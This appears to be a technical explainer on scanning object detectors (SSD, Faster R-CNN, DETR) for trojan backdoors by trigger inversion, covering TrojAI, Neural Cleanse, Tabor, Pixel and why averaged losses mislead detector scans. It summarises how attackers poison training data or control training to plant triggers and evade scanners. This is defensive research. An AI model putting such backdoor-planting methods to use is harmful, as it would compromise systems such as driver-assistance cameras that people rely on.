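# Trojan detection in object detection models: trigger inversion on SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR

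## What is a trojaned object detector, and how do SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR produce their boxes?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "bus" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras rely on such networks. A trojaned object detector works normally unless a particular small pattern, the trigger, appears in the image, in which case it makes a mistake that someone chose in advance. Researchers call this hidden behaviour either a Trojan or a backdoor. A scanner is a program that checks whether a trained model contains one.

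Traffic signs are the simplest example. For round 13 of TrojAI, a US research programme on Trojans, the standards institute NIST trained detectors on invented traffic signs pasted onto road scenes, according to its data documentation page, *object-detection-feb2023*. Both clean and trojaned detectors draw a box round the sign. If a small coloured polygon is added to the sign, however, the trojaned detector returns no box for it, even though the sign is still visible and the rest of the scene is unchanged. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a blue patch that makes a box disappear in this way, and a yellow patch that makes the detector label a pizza as a giraffe.

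These triggers are edits to image files, and a physical trigger, such as a printed sticker on a real sign, is harder to make work. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors trained on digital triggers generalised poorly to physical ones. Its own attack transfers to real traffic signs better than earlier attacks did, so the gap depends at least partly on how the attacker trains the model.

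### Who plants the backdoor, and what the defender has

The least demanding attack needs no access to the victim's computers. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who takes a public dataset, pastes the trigger into a small share of the images, edits those images' labels to fit the intended mistake, and releases the result online. Anyone who trains a detector on that dataset in the ordinary way then gets a backdoored model.

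A stronger attacker controls the training itself. Dunnett and colleagues take this attacker seriously because companies often hire outside services to train their models or start from weights published by others. They also found that poisoned data alone does not reliably plant a backdoor in a detector, even with a much larger share of poisoned images. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) also assume in *ODSCAN* that the attacker fully controls training. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that vetting every outside dataset and model is impractical for any single organisation, so the TrojAI programme concentrated on inspecting models after training.

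The defender has downloaded a finished model and wants to know whether it is safe to use. She has its weights, so she can run it on any input and compute gradients through it. She also has a few clean images, 10 per class in Shen and colleagues' experiments and usually 20 per class in Cheng and colleagues'. She has no image that contains the trigger, and she does not know its shape or colour, which class it acts on, what it turns that class into, or whether it exists at all. Running the model on her clean images will not tell her whether it is trojaned, because a competent attacker keeps the accuracy on clean images high.

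Scanners that search for a trigger by gradient descent need the model's weights. The method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works without them, but the defender needs the model's intermediate predictions and a count of how often each class occurred in the training data.

### From thousands of candidate boxes to a short list

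The network outputs a large, fixed number of candidate boxes, which are then reduced to the short list that a user receives. SSD, one of the three detector designs in TrojAI's round 13, produces 8,732 candidates for an image of 300 by 300 pixels, while photographs in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, contain about 7.7 objects on average. Most candidates therefore lie on road, sky or wall. The network should label a box with no object in it "background", an extra class that never appears in the final output.

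Two filters reduce the candidates to a short list. The confidence filter deletes every box whose confidence falls below a threshold, 0.05 in the description by Cheng and colleagues. Non-maximum suppression, or NMS, then removes duplicates. It takes the most confident remaining box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next most confident box. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

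IoU(A, B) = area shared by A and B ÷ area covered by A and B together

It is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical boxes. A common limit for NMS is 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the process with a picture of a bear and four candidate boxes. Coordinates run from 0 to 1 across and down the image.

| Box | Class | Top-left corner | Bottom-right corner | Confidence | What happens to it |
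|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | kite | (0.05, 0.50) | (0.22, 0.80) | 0.01 | the confidence filter deletes it |
| B | bear | (0.70, 0.45) | (0.97, 0.70) | 0.02 | the confidence filter deletes it |
| C | bear | (0.30, 0.05) | (0.80, 0.85) | 0.73 | NMS deletes it |
| D | bear | (0.25, 0.10) | (0.75, 0.90) | 0.92 | it stays |

Boxes C and D each measure 0.5 by 0.8, so each has an area of 0.40. They overlap in a rectangle from 0.30 to 0.75 across and from 0.10 to 0.85 down, which has an area of 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.3375. Together they cover 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.3375 = 0.4625. Their IoU is 0.3375 ÷ 0.4625, or about 0.73. C is discarded because this exceeds 0.5, both boxes have the label "bear", and D has the higher confidence.

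The same four boxes show why a detector is awkward to attack and to scan. Suppose a trigger changes the label of D from "bear" to "kite". NMS compares only boxes of the same class, so nothing suppresses C, and the output contains a kite and a bear in nearly the same place. If the trigger instead turns D into background, C again survives and the detector still finds the bear. To make the detector miss the animal, the trigger has to push every confident bear box on it below the threshold, whereas changing one box is enough to add a wrong label.

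### Three ways to make candidate boxes

NIST chose SSD to represent single-stage detectors, Faster R-CNN to represent two-stage detectors, and DETR to represent transformer-based detectors. The three models differ in where their candidate boxes come from.

Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), in *SSD*, built the single-stage design. The image first goes through VGG-16, a network made for classifying whole images, and then through extra convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and produces a grid of numbers, a feature map, and each of the extra layers produces a coarser grid than the one before. SSD makes predictions from six such grids, from 38 by 38 cells down to a single cell. Each cell has four or six anchors (Liu and colleagues call them default boxes), whose position, size and shape are fixed in advance. Fine grids serve small objects and coarse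 grids large ones. For every anchor, the network computes a score for each class and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object. The total comes to

38² × 4 + 19² × 6 + 10² × 6 + 5² × 6 + 3² × 4 + 1 × 4 = 8,732.

SSD does all of this in one forward pass. The original version then drops boxes with confidence below 0.01, applies NMS at an IoU threshold of 0.45, and keeps at most 200 boxes per image.

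Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. In the first, a small region proposal network slides over the feature map and evaluates nine anchors at each position, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gives about 60 by 40 positions and so roughly 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, the network computes a correction to the box and a score for whether it contains an object of any class. NMS with a loose overlap threshold of 0.7 reduces these to about 2,000 proposals, and at test time 300 of them are enough for good accuracy.

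The second stage of Faster R-CNN reuses the network from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). This network takes the part of the feature map inside each proposal and pools it into a small grid of fixed size (7 by 7, for instance). From this grid it computes a probability for each object class and for the background, along with a separate box correction for each class. A last round of NMS, run separately for each class, gives the output. The detector can therefore miss an object because the proposal network fails to put a box on it or because the classifier labels the box as background.

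*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that uses neither anchors nor proposals. DETR first passes the image through a convolutional network, its backbone, which produces a feature map with 1/32 of the image's height and width. The standard version uses ResNet-50, which accounts for 23.5 million of the model's 41.3 million parameters. A transformer encoder then treats the cells of the feature map as a sequence and updates each cell with information from all the others, an operation called self-attention. The transformer's decoder starts from 100 learned vectors, called object queries. In each of its six layers, the queries exchange information with each other and collect information from the encoded image. Finally, a small network converts each query into either one class and one box or the label "no object", DETR's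 name for the background class. An average COCO image contains seven objects, so more than 90 of its 100 queries should be labelled "no object".

DETR needs no NMS because of how it is trained. Training a detector requires a rule that decides whether the correct answer for each candidate box is an object or background. This rule is called box matching, and the original papers define it as follows.

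| Stage | Candidate boxes | Boxes that count as an object | Boxes that count as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 8,732 anchors | the best-overlapping anchor for each object, and any anchor with IoU above 0.5 | the rest, of which training uses at most three for each object box |
| Faster R-CNN, proposals | about 20,000 anchors | the best-overlapping anchor for each object, and any anchor with IoU above 0.7 | anchors with IoU below 0.3 for every object; training ignores those in between |
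| Faster R-CNN, classifier | about 2,000 proposals | proposals with IoU of at least 0.5 | proposals whose best IoU lies between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| DETR | 100 queries | exactly one query for each object | all other queries |

Training for SSD and Faster R-CNN rewards several boxes for finding the same object, so both produce duplicates that NMS has to remove. DETR's training pairs each object with a single query. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one assignment with the best total score. A pair scores higher when the query gives more probability to the object's true class and when its box fits better. If an image holds two objects, two of the 100 queries are trained to return them and the other 98 to return "no object". Training penalizes a second query that returns the same object, and self-attention between the queries lets the network avoid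 such duplicates.

Carion and colleagues checked this by adding NMS after each layer of the decoder. NMS improved the results after the first layer, because the queries had not yet exchanged information and several returned the same object. It slightly lowered accuracy after the last layers, because it deleted correct boxes. A confident box in a trained DETR usually has no near-copies underneath it, unlike box D, which had box C underneath it.

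The numbers in the table describe the designs as first published. NIST took its models from the PyTorch and Hugging Face libraries, and thresholds vary between implementations (the two confidence filters above, for example, are 0.01 and 0.05).

### What a trigger can do to a box

TrojAI used four kinds of backdoor, which NIST defines by their effect:

- A misclassification trigger changes the label of an object's box to another class.
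- An evasion trigger deletes the box.
- An injection trigger adds a box around the trigger itself.
- A localization trigger moves the box up, down, left or right by the box's own size.

Other researchers call evasion "disappearance" and injection "generation" or "appearing", with much the same meanings. *ODPure* (2026) lists misclassification, disappearance and generation, but has no separate category for boxes that move.

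An attacker who poisons the training data produces the desired effect by changing the images and their labels, leaving the training procedure unchanged. In the attacks of Chan and colleagues, the attacker causes misclassification by pasting the trigger on the top-left corner of an object and changing the object's class label but not its box. For disappearance, the attacker pastes the trigger in the same place and deletes the object's box from the labels. For generation, the attacker pastes the trigger at a random position and adds a new box centred on it to the labels.

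Separate scanners for each effect would multiply the defender's work, and Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for one definition that covers all of them. Take an image x, stamp the trigger t on it, run the model M, and apply the filters P. Let bᵥ and yᵥ be the box and class of the victim, bₜ the position of the trigger, and yₜ the target class. The model has a backdoor if

(bᵥ, yᵥ) ∉ P(M(x ⊕ t)) and (F(bᵥ, bₜ), yₜ) ∈ P(M(x ⊕ t)).

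The victim box disappears and a target box appears. F determines where the new box goes, and each of the four effects corresponds to a particular choice of F and the two classes.

| Effect | Victim class | Target class | Place of the target box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | an object class | a different object class | on the victim: F = bᵥ |
| Evasion | an object class | background | no visible box |
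| Injection | background | an object class | on the trigger: F = bₜ |
| Localization | an object class | the same class | beside the victim: F = bᵥ + c, for a constant shift c |

A trojan can make objects appear, disappear or seem to move by changing which boxes the detector classifies as background. Thousands of background boxes already cover the image, so a "ghost" object is a background box that has changed its label, and a missing object is an object box that has become background. An apparent movement is two misclassifications, in which the box on the object becomes background and a background box next to it takes the object's label. Dunnett and colleagues used part of this idea to build attacks, with a single training penalty for misclassification and disappearance that treats disappearance as misclassification to background.

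The final output never lists background boxes, so it shows evasion only as the victim's disappearance and injection only as the target's appearance. The full switch between background and the victim or target class is visible among the candidate boxes, before filtering.

Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the definition will cover future attacks, and it already fits Detector Collapse poorly. In this attack, which Wang and colleagues used in their tests, a single trigger disrupts detection across the whole scene, making the detector mislabel some objects, miss others and report objects that aren't there. No particular victim class turns into a particular target class, so a scanner that tries pairs of victim and target classes has no obvious pair to find.

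Triggers can also be local or global. In NIST's usage, a local trigger affects only the object it sits on, while a global trigger affects every box of the victim class in the image. If an image shows three stop signs, a local evasion trigger on one makes the detector miss that sign, and a global one makes it miss all three. *BadDet* uses "global" more broadly, for an attack that puts one trigger in the corner of the image and makes the detector label every object, whatever its class, as the target class.

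### Measuring the attack, the detector and the scanner

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images on which a trigger produces the intended effect, so a patch that works on 18 images out of 20 has an ASR of 90%. Success needs a careful definition for a detector. Shen and colleagues count a misclassification as successful if at least one box in the final output has the target class, so the picture with both a kite and a bear counts as a success.

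A high attack success rate (ASR) can describe a detector that replaces the original class with the attacker's target class, or one that reports both. Dunnett and colleagues planted the BadDet misclassification attack in a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO and found an ASR of 99.5%. Yet the true detection rate, their measure of how often the detector still reports the original class, was 45%. On DINO, a later transformer detector, it was 58%. Their own attack reached the same ASR on Faster R-CNN with a true detection rate of 3%.

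Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's accuracy. For each class, the detector's boxes are sorted from most to least confident. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. A box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object exceeds a set threshold, often 0.5. The average precision for a class is the area under its precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Many COCO results also average over several IoU thresholds.

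An attacker can judge how well a backdoor is hidden by the detector's mAP on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues report an mAP of 37.0 for a clean Faster R-CNN and 36.1 for one with a backdoor that made it miss more than 98% of triggered objects. DINO's mAP fell further, from 50.4 to 44.4. Even that drop would be hard for a defender to use, because the defender has no clean version of the model to compare it with.

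mAP is a poor measure of the attack itself. If a trigger suppresses every detection of one class among eighty, the mean hardly changes, as Chan and colleagues recognised. mAP can also fall because the trigger produces duplicate or stray boxes, even though every object is still detected. Detectors with equal scores can also perform quite differently. Carion and colleagues found that DETR and a well-tuned Faster R-CNN both reached an average precision of 42.0 on COCO, but DETR scored higher on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and lower on small ones (20.5 against 26.6).

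ROC-AUC measures how well a scanner separates trojaned models from clean ones. The scanner gives each model a suspicion score, and ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a trojaned and a clean model. The trojaned model scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

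Unlike plain accuracy, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold between "clean" and "trojaned". Published accuracies can overstate a scanner's performance for this reason. In their main comparison, for example, Wang and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the test models themselves. A defender with a single downloaded detector cannot do that. She has to fix a threshold beforehand, using models whose status she already knows, and a scanner with a good ROC-AUC can still misclassify her detector if those models differ from it.

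## How does trigger inversion expose a backdoor in an image classifier?

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The defender uses gradient descent to search for a small patch that makes the model put clean images in a chosen wrong class, then repeats the search for every class and checks whether one needs a much smaller patch than the rest. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced this procedure, and the scanners Tabor (2019) and Pixel (2022) refine it.

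### Why a backdoor makes one class easy to reach

Suppose an attacker pastes a 4-by-4-pixel white square into the corner of a tenth of the training images for a traffic-sign classifier and relabels those images "stop". The images come from many classes, so the network learns to predict "stop" whenever the square is present. A patch that turns every sign into "stop" normally needs many pixels in a clean network, because it has to outweigh all the features that distinguish the other signs, but it needs only 16 in the poisoned network.

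Let δᵢ be the size of the smallest patch that moves images of all other classes into class i, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger for target class t. Wang and colleagues expect that

δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every uninfected class i.

The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on all images, because the trigger is one of the patches that δₜ ranges over. The second is an assumption about networks, and it can fail if a clean class happens to be easy to reach or if an attacker chooses a large trigger.

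### The search for a patch

Neural Cleanse describes a patch with two arrays. The pattern p holds a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. Stamping the patch on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern has 40 there and the mask is 0.25, the new brightness is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. Real triggers in these attacks use only 0 and 1 in the mask. The scanner allows values in between because gradient descent needs quantities that it can change gradually.

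For a suspected target class t, the scanner then solves

minimise over m and p: the average of L(f(x′), t) over the clean images + λ · ‖m‖₁.

Here f is the classifier and L is the cross-entropy loss, which equals −ln q when the model gives the target class probability q. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.01 for a probability of 99%. The second term, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of all mask values and measures the size of the patch. The weight λ balances the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the classifier keeps misclassifying more than 99% of the clean images when the patch is applied. Patch sizes can then be compared across classes because every patch meets the same success threshold.

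The search works only if the loss falls as the patch improves, which it does on a classifier. Shen and colleagues plotted the loss and the ASR over 50 steps of such a search, and the loss fell as the ASR rose. Arithmetic explains much of this. If the loss on an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the target class has a probability above one half, so the model must predict it. Every image on which the patch fails therefore adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. If the average loss is 0.1, the patch fails on at most 0.1 ÷ 0.69 of the images, so its ASR is at least 85%. This bound depends on the model making a single prediction per image.

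### The outlier test

After one search per class, the scanner has a list of mask sizes and has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. Take an invented classifier with ten classes:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
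| Mask size | 96 | 104 | 88 | 110 | 92 | 100 | 18 | 107 | 85 | 98 |
| Distance from the median | 1 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 79 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The median mask size is 97, and the median distance from it is 8. Multiplying 8 by 1.4826 gives 11.9, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. Dividing each class's distance by 11.9 gives its anomaly index. The scanner flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags class 7 and reports the model as trojaned. The patch for class 7 is the scanner's reconstruction of the trigger.

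The median barely changes with one extreme value but can shift substantially with many. Suppose that five of the ten classes have backdoors and need patches of 18, 20, 22, 25 and 28, while the others need 96, 98, 100, 104 and 107. The median is now 62 and the MAD is 39, so the smallest patch has an index of only 0.8 and the model passes as clean. Neural Cleanse therefore assumes that most classes are uninfected. In practice, detection can become difficult even when fewer than half the classes are infected. On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, Wang and colleagues found it very difficult once more than eight classes had backdoors.

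### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six infected classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, along with clean versions of them. Every infected model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. The scanner identified the target class in every infected model, but in a face classifier with 1,283 classes it also flagged 23 harmless classes.

The reconstructed patches were often smaller than the real triggers. In one face classifier, the attacker's square covered 576 pixels and the reconstruction had a mask size of 171. In another, whose attacker had tuned the trigger to particular neurons, the sizes were 3,481 and 311, and the reconstruction appeared in a different part of the image. The scanner had found a smaller pattern that activated the same backdoor. Such a pattern is enough for detection, but it exists only if the backdoor also responds to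 approximations of the trigger.

The test failed on large triggers. In 32-by-32-pixel traffic-sign images, once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the infected class required a patch as large as the clean classes did.

The standard search looks for a patch that works on images from all classes, so it can miss a backdoor that acts on only one victim class. Wang and colleagues instead ran a separate search for each ordered pair of victim and target classes, and detected a backdoor of this kind in a digit classifier. For a classifier with 43 classes, this raises the number of searches from 43 to 43 × 42 = 1,806.

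Even without pairs, scanning the face classifier with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones cut this to 1.3 hours. K-Arm, a later scanner described by Reese and colleagues, works on one class at a time and favours classes whose patch is small or shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so other classes can still be selected. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with scanners that invert a trigger for every class. In one TrojAI model, the true target's patch remained larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round, so a scanner that discards classes too early can miss the target.

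### Tabor: ruling out implausible patches

The search returns some patch for every class, even in a clean model. To find out what the false ones look like, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, ran the plain search on one clean and one infected traffic-sign classifier. Some false patches were scattered specks, some were very large, and some covered the sign itself. Even when the search found the real trigger, the patch could spill over its edges. Tabor has a penalty for each fault:

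- For size, it penalises large values in the mask and also any colour in the pattern outside the mask.
- For scatter, it adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. A solid block of 2 by 2 pixels costs 8, while four separate pixels cost 16.
- For blocking, it cuts the patched area out of the image and penalises the patch if the model no longer recognises the true class.
- For spilling over, it shows the model the patch on an otherwise blank image and penalises the patch if the model does not predict the target class. This favours patches made up of the pixels that actually cause the mistake.

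Tabor also changes the score used in the outlier test. The new score combines the patch's size, scatter and success rate with the model's accuracy in the last two checks.

Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely when triggers vary in size, shape and position, and that Tabor does much better. Wang and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse, their scanner, could handle triangles, checkerboards and squares of random colours, so its performance seems to depend on the set-up. Tabor also makes narrow assumptions. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of the image, where a trigger does not hide the object. Attackers of object detectors often paste the trigger onto the object, and Tabor's blocking penalty then penalises a true trigger that hides too much of it.

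### Pixel: removing the mask

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, traced a different weakness to the product m ⊙ p. In the stamping formula, the gradient for a pixel's colour is proportional to its mask value, so the colour hardly changes where the mask is near 0. The gradient for the mask is proportional to the difference between the pattern and the image, so the mask hardly changes where the two colours are close. The search can settle on a poor patch because neither variable can change much until the other does.

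Neural Cleanse also tends to leave many faint changes across the image. Tao and colleagues used it to find a patch that would make a clean classifier of 32 by 32 images label planes as dogs. The patch altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and had an ASR of 66%. Most of the changes were slight, but the ASR dropped quickly once they had removed all but the strongest 150. Their own method altered 39 pixels and reached an ASR of 83%.

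Their method, which later comparisons call Pixel, has no mask. Each pixel has one variable for brightening, b₊, and one for darkening, b₋:

x′ = clip(x + 255 · ½(tanh b₊ + 1) − 255 · ½(tanh b₋ + 1)),

where "clip" keeps the result within the valid range of brightness. The function ½(tanh b + 1) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 with long flat ends. At b = −3 it is 0.0025, which changes the brightness by less than one step out of 255. A pixel that the patch does not need can rest on this flat end. With a single variable for both directions, "no change" would lie on the steep middle of the curve, where the search rarely comes to rest. The penalty on size adds up similar curves for all pixels, taking the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

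On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, Neural Cleanse's patches changed more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels, while Pixel's changed several hundred, had a higher attack success rate and took half the time. But these patches came from clean models, and smaller patches help a scanner only if the infected class's patch shrinks more than those of the other classes. The evidence for this is mixed. When Tao and colleagues added Pixel to K-Arm and scanned 300 TrojAI classifiers, accuracy rose by 2% from about 90%. The gain was larger on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image. Neural Cleanse missed all four WaNet models, with anomaly indices from 1.03 to 1.74, while Pixel caught all four, with indices from 2.25 to 3.15.

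### The verdict from TrojAI, and what a detector changes

By the end of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion to be "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. They counted acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. In the first four image-classification rounds, the Purdue team reached ROC-AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92. A team from Indiana University reached only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same rounds, so using trigger inversion does not guarantee a good scanner.

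The summary also somewhat overstates how well trigger inversion works. It includes two perfect scores from reinforcement learning, although Reese and colleagues say the method used there does not explicitly invert a trigger. Some image scanners had also replaced the simple outlier test with a classifier trained on models known to be clean or trojaned, so their scores depend on those training models as well as on the inversion.

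Reese and colleagues note that the method is slow, needs careful tuning, and assumes a small and consistent trigger. It can also work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target class or when the trigger resembles ordinary image content. Wang and colleagues had tested the case of several triggers by planting nine in one traffic-sign classifier. A single run found only one of them, which is enough to reject the model but not to repair it. Attackers can also evade gradient-based inversion by using GRASP, a training method from the same programme that changes how sharply the model responds near the trigger.

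Triggers that alter the style of a whole image are a further gap, as Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out, because no fixed patch reproduces them. This matters less for detectors, whose triggers are mostly patches that someone could attach to a physical object. Other assumptions matter more:

- A classifier gives one label per image, so the loss measures the outcome that the attacker wants. A detector's loss also counts the many candidate boxes that never reach the output.
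- The search gives every clean sample equal weight, as if the trigger affected all of them equally. Shen and colleagues found that a trigger's effect varies greatly between the boxes of a detector, even around a single object.
- The search expects one small patch in a fixed place, and it expects approximations of the trigger to work. In a detector, the trigger's position may depend on the object, and Cheng and colleagues warn that attackers can train the model to ignore near copies.
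- One search per class is affordable for a classifier with few classes. Backdoors in detectors usually act on one victim class, so the scanner has to consider pairs of classes, with the background as a possible member of each pair.

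## Why can the loss fall without producing a working trigger in a detector?

Anyone who wants to run Neural Cleanse on a detector has to decide which of its many outputs the patch should change. Shen and colleagues began with the obvious choice, every candidate box that lies on the victim. Take a clean image with a victim in the box bᵥ, stamp the patch on it, and collect all candidate boxes whose IoU with bᵥ is at least 0.5. The scanner then solves

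minimise over m and p: the average of −ln qₖ over all collected boxes and all images + λ · ‖m‖₁,

where qₖ is the probability of the target class in box k. As before, m is the mask, p is the pattern, and the last term penalises large patches. For an evasion backdoor, the target class is the background.

The only change from the classifier version is the extra average over boxes, but it is enough to stop the loss from tracking the attack success rate (ASR). Shen and colleagues call this loss misalignment. It affects every adapted scanner in their comparison because they all use this loss. Cheng and colleagues adapted the same scanners in much the same way, except that for injection backdoors they optimised over all background boxes.

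### Two failed searches

Shen and colleagues plotted the loss and the ASR over 50 steps for two trojaned detectors from TrojAI's round 13. In one, a Faster R-CNN with an evasion backdoor, the loss dropped below 0.1 but the ASR stayed at 0% because the detector still found the object in every image. In a classifier, an average loss of 0.1 guarantees an ASR of at least 85%.

The other detector had a misclassification backdoor. During the search, the loss fell only slightly and stayed above 10, while the ASR remained low and at times decreased.

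Neural Cleanse, adapted in this way, was 58% accurate on TrojAI's detectors. Shen and colleagues experimented on 168 detectors, of which 100 were clean, so a scanner that labeled every model clean would have been about 60% accurate.

### Ten boxes out of 84

To find the cause, Shen and colleagues skipped the search and stamped the attacker's own trigger on an image. They then compared the target-class probability of each box near the victim with and without the trigger.

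In a model with a misclassification backdoor, 84 boxes overlapped the victim enough to count. The trigger sharply raised the target class's probability in about 10 of them. In the others, that probability rose by no more than 10⁻¹⁰ on average. In a model with an evasion backdoor, about 85% of the boxes near the victim already had a high background probability without the trigger, and the trigger changed only the remaining 15%.

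Both models appear to be SSDs. The box numbers on the plots run from 6851 to 8723, which fits SSD's 8,732 anchors. DETR has only 100 queries, and Faster R-CNN computes class probabilities for at most about 2,000 proposals. If the numbering runs from SSD's finest grid to its coarsest, the boxes come from four of its six grids, ranging from 19 by 19 cells to 3 by 3, so a single sign has boxes from several layers of the network.

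So few boxes respond probably because relabeling a sign changes the correct answer only for the anchors that training matches to that sign. Training treats the other anchors as background, whether or not the trigger is present. SSD matches objects to anchors in their original positions, but Shen and colleagues selected boxes by their final positions, after the network had moved and resized them. An anchor that fits the sign poorly can therefore learn to predict background even though its final box covers the sign. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation directly, and the plots cover one image from each of two models.

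### What the average hides

These boxes produce a high loss even for a successful attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without a patch all 84 boxes give the target class a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. This starting level is assumed, because Shen and colleagues report how much the probabilities rose rather than where they started. One such box has a loss of −ln 10⁻¹⁰, or about 23.03, while a box that gives the target class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.105.

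| Patch | Target-class probability in the 84 boxes | Mean loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84 at 10⁻¹⁰ | 23.0 | correct label |
| the true trigger | 10 at 0.9 and 74 at 10⁻¹⁰ | 20.3 | the target class appears |
| a useless patch | 84 at 10⁻⁵ | 11.5 | correct label |

The true trigger has the full effect the attacker wants but lowers the loss by only 12%. A patch that raises every box's target-class probability to 1 in 100,000 halves the loss, even though that probability is too low to change any detection. Gradient descent on this objective therefore moves toward the useless patch.

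For evasion, the problem is reversed, and a failed patch can have a low loss. Suppose there are 100 boxes near the victim, and each splits its probability between the background and the victim's class. The detector reports the victim if at least one box has a confidence of 0.05 or more for that class.

| Patch | Background probability in the 100 boxes | Mean loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85 at 0.99 and 15 at 0.01 | 0.70 | the detector finds the object |
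| a weak patch | 85 at 0.99 and 15 at 0.6 | 0.09 | the detector finds the object |
| a near miss | 99 at 0.99 and 1 at 0.1 | 0.03 | the detector finds the object |
| the true trigger | 100 at 0.99 | 0.01 | the detector misses the object |

The weak patch reduces the loss by almost nine tenths, but 15 boxes still detect the victim with a confidence of 0.4. With a detection threshold of 0.5, this would count as a successful evasion. The near miss fails even at that threshold because one box still detects the victim with a confidence of 0.9.

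A single box is enough to add a wrong label, so misclassification depends on the box with the highest target-class probability. Evasion depends on the box with the lowest background probability, because the object is still detected if even one box reveals it. An average over dozens of boxes is a poor measure of whether either attack works.

The classifier's guarantee also becomes almost useless for evasion. In a classifier, every image on which the patch fails adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, but in a detector the patch fails if even one box has a background probability of 0.95 or less, and that box may add as little as 0.05 to a sum that the scanner then divides by 100. The loss on an image would have to fall below about 0.0005 to guarantee that the object was gone. For misclassification, a low loss would still be proof, because the mean can fall below 0.69 only if at least one box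 gives the target class a probability above one half. But the search never gets the loss that low, because most boxes do not respond even to the true trigger.

Averaging causes the most trouble with injection backdoors, because the victim class is the background and the average therefore covers nearly all of SSD's boxes. If the target-class probability rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.9 in 10 of 8,700 boxes, a ghost object appears, but the mean loss falls only from 23.03 to 23.00.

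Attackers who design patches to fool clean detectors must also choose what to optimise. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes an early attack, AdvPatch, whose designers proposed three losses based on the detector's scores. The one that worked best minimised the highest objectness score, the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, and most later attacks kept it. This loss suits a patch that hides objects, because an object is still detected until the most confident box is gone.

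### Where the gradient comes from

The gradient of the loss can also fail to point towards the trigger, because boxes with a low target probability contribute most to it. A detector uses the softmax function to convert each box's raw class scores into probabilities. If q is the probability of the target class, the derivative of −ln q with respect to that class's raw score is q − 1. A box with q = 10⁻¹⁰ therefore contributes a gradient of size about 1, and a box with q = 0.9 contributes 0.1.

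With the true trigger in place, the 74 unaffected boxes contribute 74 to the gradient and the 10 affected boxes contribute 1 in total. Earlier in the search, the 10 affected boxes might be at 0.1 and contribute 9 out of 83. At both points, about nine tenths or more of the gradient comes from the unaffected boxes.

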